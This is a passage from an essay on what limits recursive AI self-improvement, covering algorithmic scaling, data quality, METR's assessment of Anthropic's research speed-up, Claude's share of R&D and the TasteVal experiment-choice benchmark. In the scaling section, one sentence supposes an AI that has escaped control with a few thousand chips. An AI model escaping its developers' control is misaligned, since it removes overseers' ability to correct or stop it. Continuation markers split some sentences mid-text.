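Much of this depends on whether good ideas show their value in small models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI by a researcher at the University of Chicago's XLab, gives evidence that the best ones do not. Josephson reviewed the history of language model designs and tested some of them on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights. Three techniques, for steadying training, encoding word order and speeding up attention, helped at any size and together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5 times. The transformer design gave a gain of 10 to 50 times, but only in large models. Josephson estimates that advances needing large scale account for perhaps 99 per cent of the total historical gain.

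That figure depends mostly on one discovery, since nearly all the large-scale advances in the review were the transformer or designs derived from it. Josephson also relied partly on the literature to sort the techniques, rather than testing each one at several sizes, and left out post-training. Other work suggests the same pattern, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold.

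Josephson accepts that developers may not need frontier-sized tests. Experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips are probably enough to find ideas that work at scale. A company with a million chips could use a tenth of them to run more than 300 such experiments at once, with 300 chips each. The need for scale is therefore a serious obstacle for a small group, or for an AI that has escaped with a few thousand chips, but a much weaker one for a leading developer.

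### Data

A training run also needs data. Forethought's September 2026 article on data distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage, where coverage means whether the data includes a given skill at all. Forethought expects quantity to cause little trouble during a software intelligence explosion, because software progress means getting the same ability from less computation and less data, and because researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment.

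Data quality is harder to improve. Developers have improved it by filtering out bad text, hiring experts to record their work, and having models rebuild software that people have already written. These methods all rely on what humans can already do. Once AI is better than the best humans, it has to produce better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about each problem for a long time. Forethought expects progress to slow when AI reaches this point.

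It expects a second slowdown because current models need far more examples than people do to learn a new idea. These models understand the transformer well because people have written an enormous number of explanations, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI invents a replacement, only that AI will have written about it, and a few papers in the next training set won't teach the new method nearly as well. Forethought calls this problem a "paradigm tax". AI could fall back below human level at research that uses its own inventions, until it writes a large and varied body of material about them or finds a way to learn from fewer examples.

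Forethought argues that these problems make each step harder by roughly the same proportion, so later steps can still be faster than earlier ones. It thinks the problems are unlikely to more than double the length of an intelligence explosion.

The case against this is that better data could account for a large fraction of past software progress, as Forethought accepts. In Patel and Han's experiments on small models, better text accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If data stopped improving, software would improve at about a third of its former rate. By Forethought's reasoning, r, the measure of returns to research, would shrink in the same proportion. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate would then fall from 1.2 to about 0.4, well below the 1 needed for acceleration. Data is unlikely to stop improving entirely, since reinforcement learning already produces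 some better-than-human examples, but slowing software progress by a fifth would be enough to take r below 1.

The handicap may also grow from one step to the next. AI has to use inference to make its own examples, and longer thinking brings diminishing returns. If each improvement in data takes more thinking than the last, making the data will take more and more chips, and on fixed hardware those chips have to be taken from experiments. Nobody has tested Forethought's judgement that the handicap stays constant.

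Data could also hold back some abilities more than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms while its ability at most other work rises much more slowly. Forethought replies that a learning method developed on one kind of task usually works on others, as AlphaZero's did for chess and Go. A thousand people in a given job could record their work for four months and provide about 300 years of experience. Forethought expects AI to automate most work in competitive industries within about a year of an intelligence explosion.

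Forethought is less confident about the period before AI can do all of AI research. There is plenty of data about programming but there are few examples of good judgement about which research to do. If skills learned through reinforcement learning keep transferring poorly between tasks, developers may have to build training data for most parts of the research process, which could delay automation considerably.

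### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about current progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

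METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

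Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors progress faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what it had to leave out. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

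Public statements had already given a slightly different impression from the private figures. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August said AI had made its research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 for one of the main indicators from numbers in the private version of that report, although Anthropic thought its own central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

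METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below half. It uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which is the CES formula with ρ at 0 and slightly unequal weights. If AI made research labour four times as productive and research compute stayed the same, progress would be 2.1 times as fast. If research compute also quadrupled, progress would be four times as fast.

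The dispute is partly about how to count chips that Anthropic bought because AI had made its researchers more productive. For a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stays fixed, Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful. It suggests that Anthropic would have sped up considerably less without the extra computing power.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's findings as showing no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is some evidence against every limit discussed here, including retraining. But the supply of chips was large and growing, so a shortage of experiments would have been hard to detect.

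The twofold figure is a speed-up in one company's benchmark scores over about a year. It does not show how fast AI would improve on fixed hardware. If software normally provides half of all progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and the contribution from hardware stayed the same, software must have improved three times as fast to double the total. In their middle estimate, an explosion starts when software improves eight times as fast as normal. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The twofold figure can't show whether it compounds, because it records only one doubling of the pace.

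*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates whether AI progress would keep accelerating without more hardware or people. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to keep accelerating, those points would have to double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15 per cent per point. Reports from AI engineers suggest the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, so 4.5 points would raise productivity only about 1.5-fold. The calculation is rough, by the paper's own account, and the gain per point has been rising.

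### How much of the research Claude leads

In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this figure, and people supervised the work. The estimate measures how much of the work Claude directs, which could differ greatly from its share of the discoveries.

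Even a perfectly accurate 26 per cent would not give the speed of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives the most research possible when AI can do a fraction α of the tasks, with unlimited effective compute, and people have to do the rest:

maximum research = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here L is human labour and σ describes how easily one task can replace another. At σ = 0 no task can replace any other, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. If AI could do only the 26 per cent of work that Claude now leads, research could be at most 1.35 times as fast with σ at 0, and 1.8 times with σ at 0.5. If AI could do 90 per cent, the limits would be 10 times and 100 times. These limits show how much the speed of research still depends on the work that people lead, but they don't apply to Anthropic's present speed, because Claude also helps people with that work.

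Counts of code are a worse guide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports about eight times as much code per engineer as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Staff surveys have similar problems. Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI help is as valuable as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

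### Choosing better experiments

If experiments are scarce, an AI that chooses them well can get more from the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing text for pretraining or fine-tuning a model. The AI being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task was the standard.

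If a model needs 10 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the expert 20, its "compute multiplier" is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

This affects the CES argument because a multiplier on experiments works like extra chips. In the earlier example, with ρ at −0.4 and a hundred times the labour, progress was 3.9 times as fast. If each experiment were also worth 2.3 times as much, progress would be 7.9 times as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn also added their trend to the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which had left this effect out. Acceleration then becomes self-sustaining for most plausible parameter values, but only if AI runs the whole laboratory. It does not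 become self-sustaining if a third of research spending still goes to people and more than about 30 per cent goes to experiments.

Several results suggest caution about applying the trend to a leading AI company:

- The quality of the models' final results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models have mainly become quicker at reaching results of a given standard.
- Of 540 solutions that the researchers classified, none contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known techniques.
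- When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two Claude models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance.
- Every task ran on a single chip and gave quick, reliable scores, which frontier research seldom does.

The human experts were also better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest of them measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. But an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt, so the models might do better with a larger budget. Making Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments cost 53 per cent more but raised its efficiency by only an estimated 38 per cent, and the error range includes no gain.

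TasteVal measures how efficiently the researcher works on a given problem. It doesn't test whether an AI can choose which problems are worth solving and can't show how quickly discoveries in small models lead to better large ones.

### Where retraining ranks

For now, computing power for experiments and the work people still do both seem to limit progress more than retraining does. Experiments and related research take most of the R&D computing budget, while final training runs take a much smaller share and can overlap. Anthropic estimates that people still lead about three-quarters of its R&D work. The company roughly doubled its pace while its large runs, as far as outsiders can tell, still took about three months.

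Retraining would matter more if AI took over the research. If progress were ten times faster than normal, a 90-day training run would last as long as it took to make two and a half years of ordinary progress. Whether retraining then became the main limit would depend largely on ρ. If ρ were −0.4, a shortage of experiments would keep progress below six times today's pace, even with very short training runs, unless AI made each experiment more useful. If ρ were close to 0, experiments would not limit progress much at first, and a first training run of 100 days could delay an explosion more than anything else. In Davidson's model, such a run makes the explosion take about three times as long.

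Data ranks below retraining in that second case if Forethought is right that a shortage of data would make an explosion less than twice as long. This is the least certain part of the ranking, because it rests on one organisation's judgement and applies only once AI can do the research. Before then, a shortage of data about how to do research well could easily cause a longer delay than the training runs.
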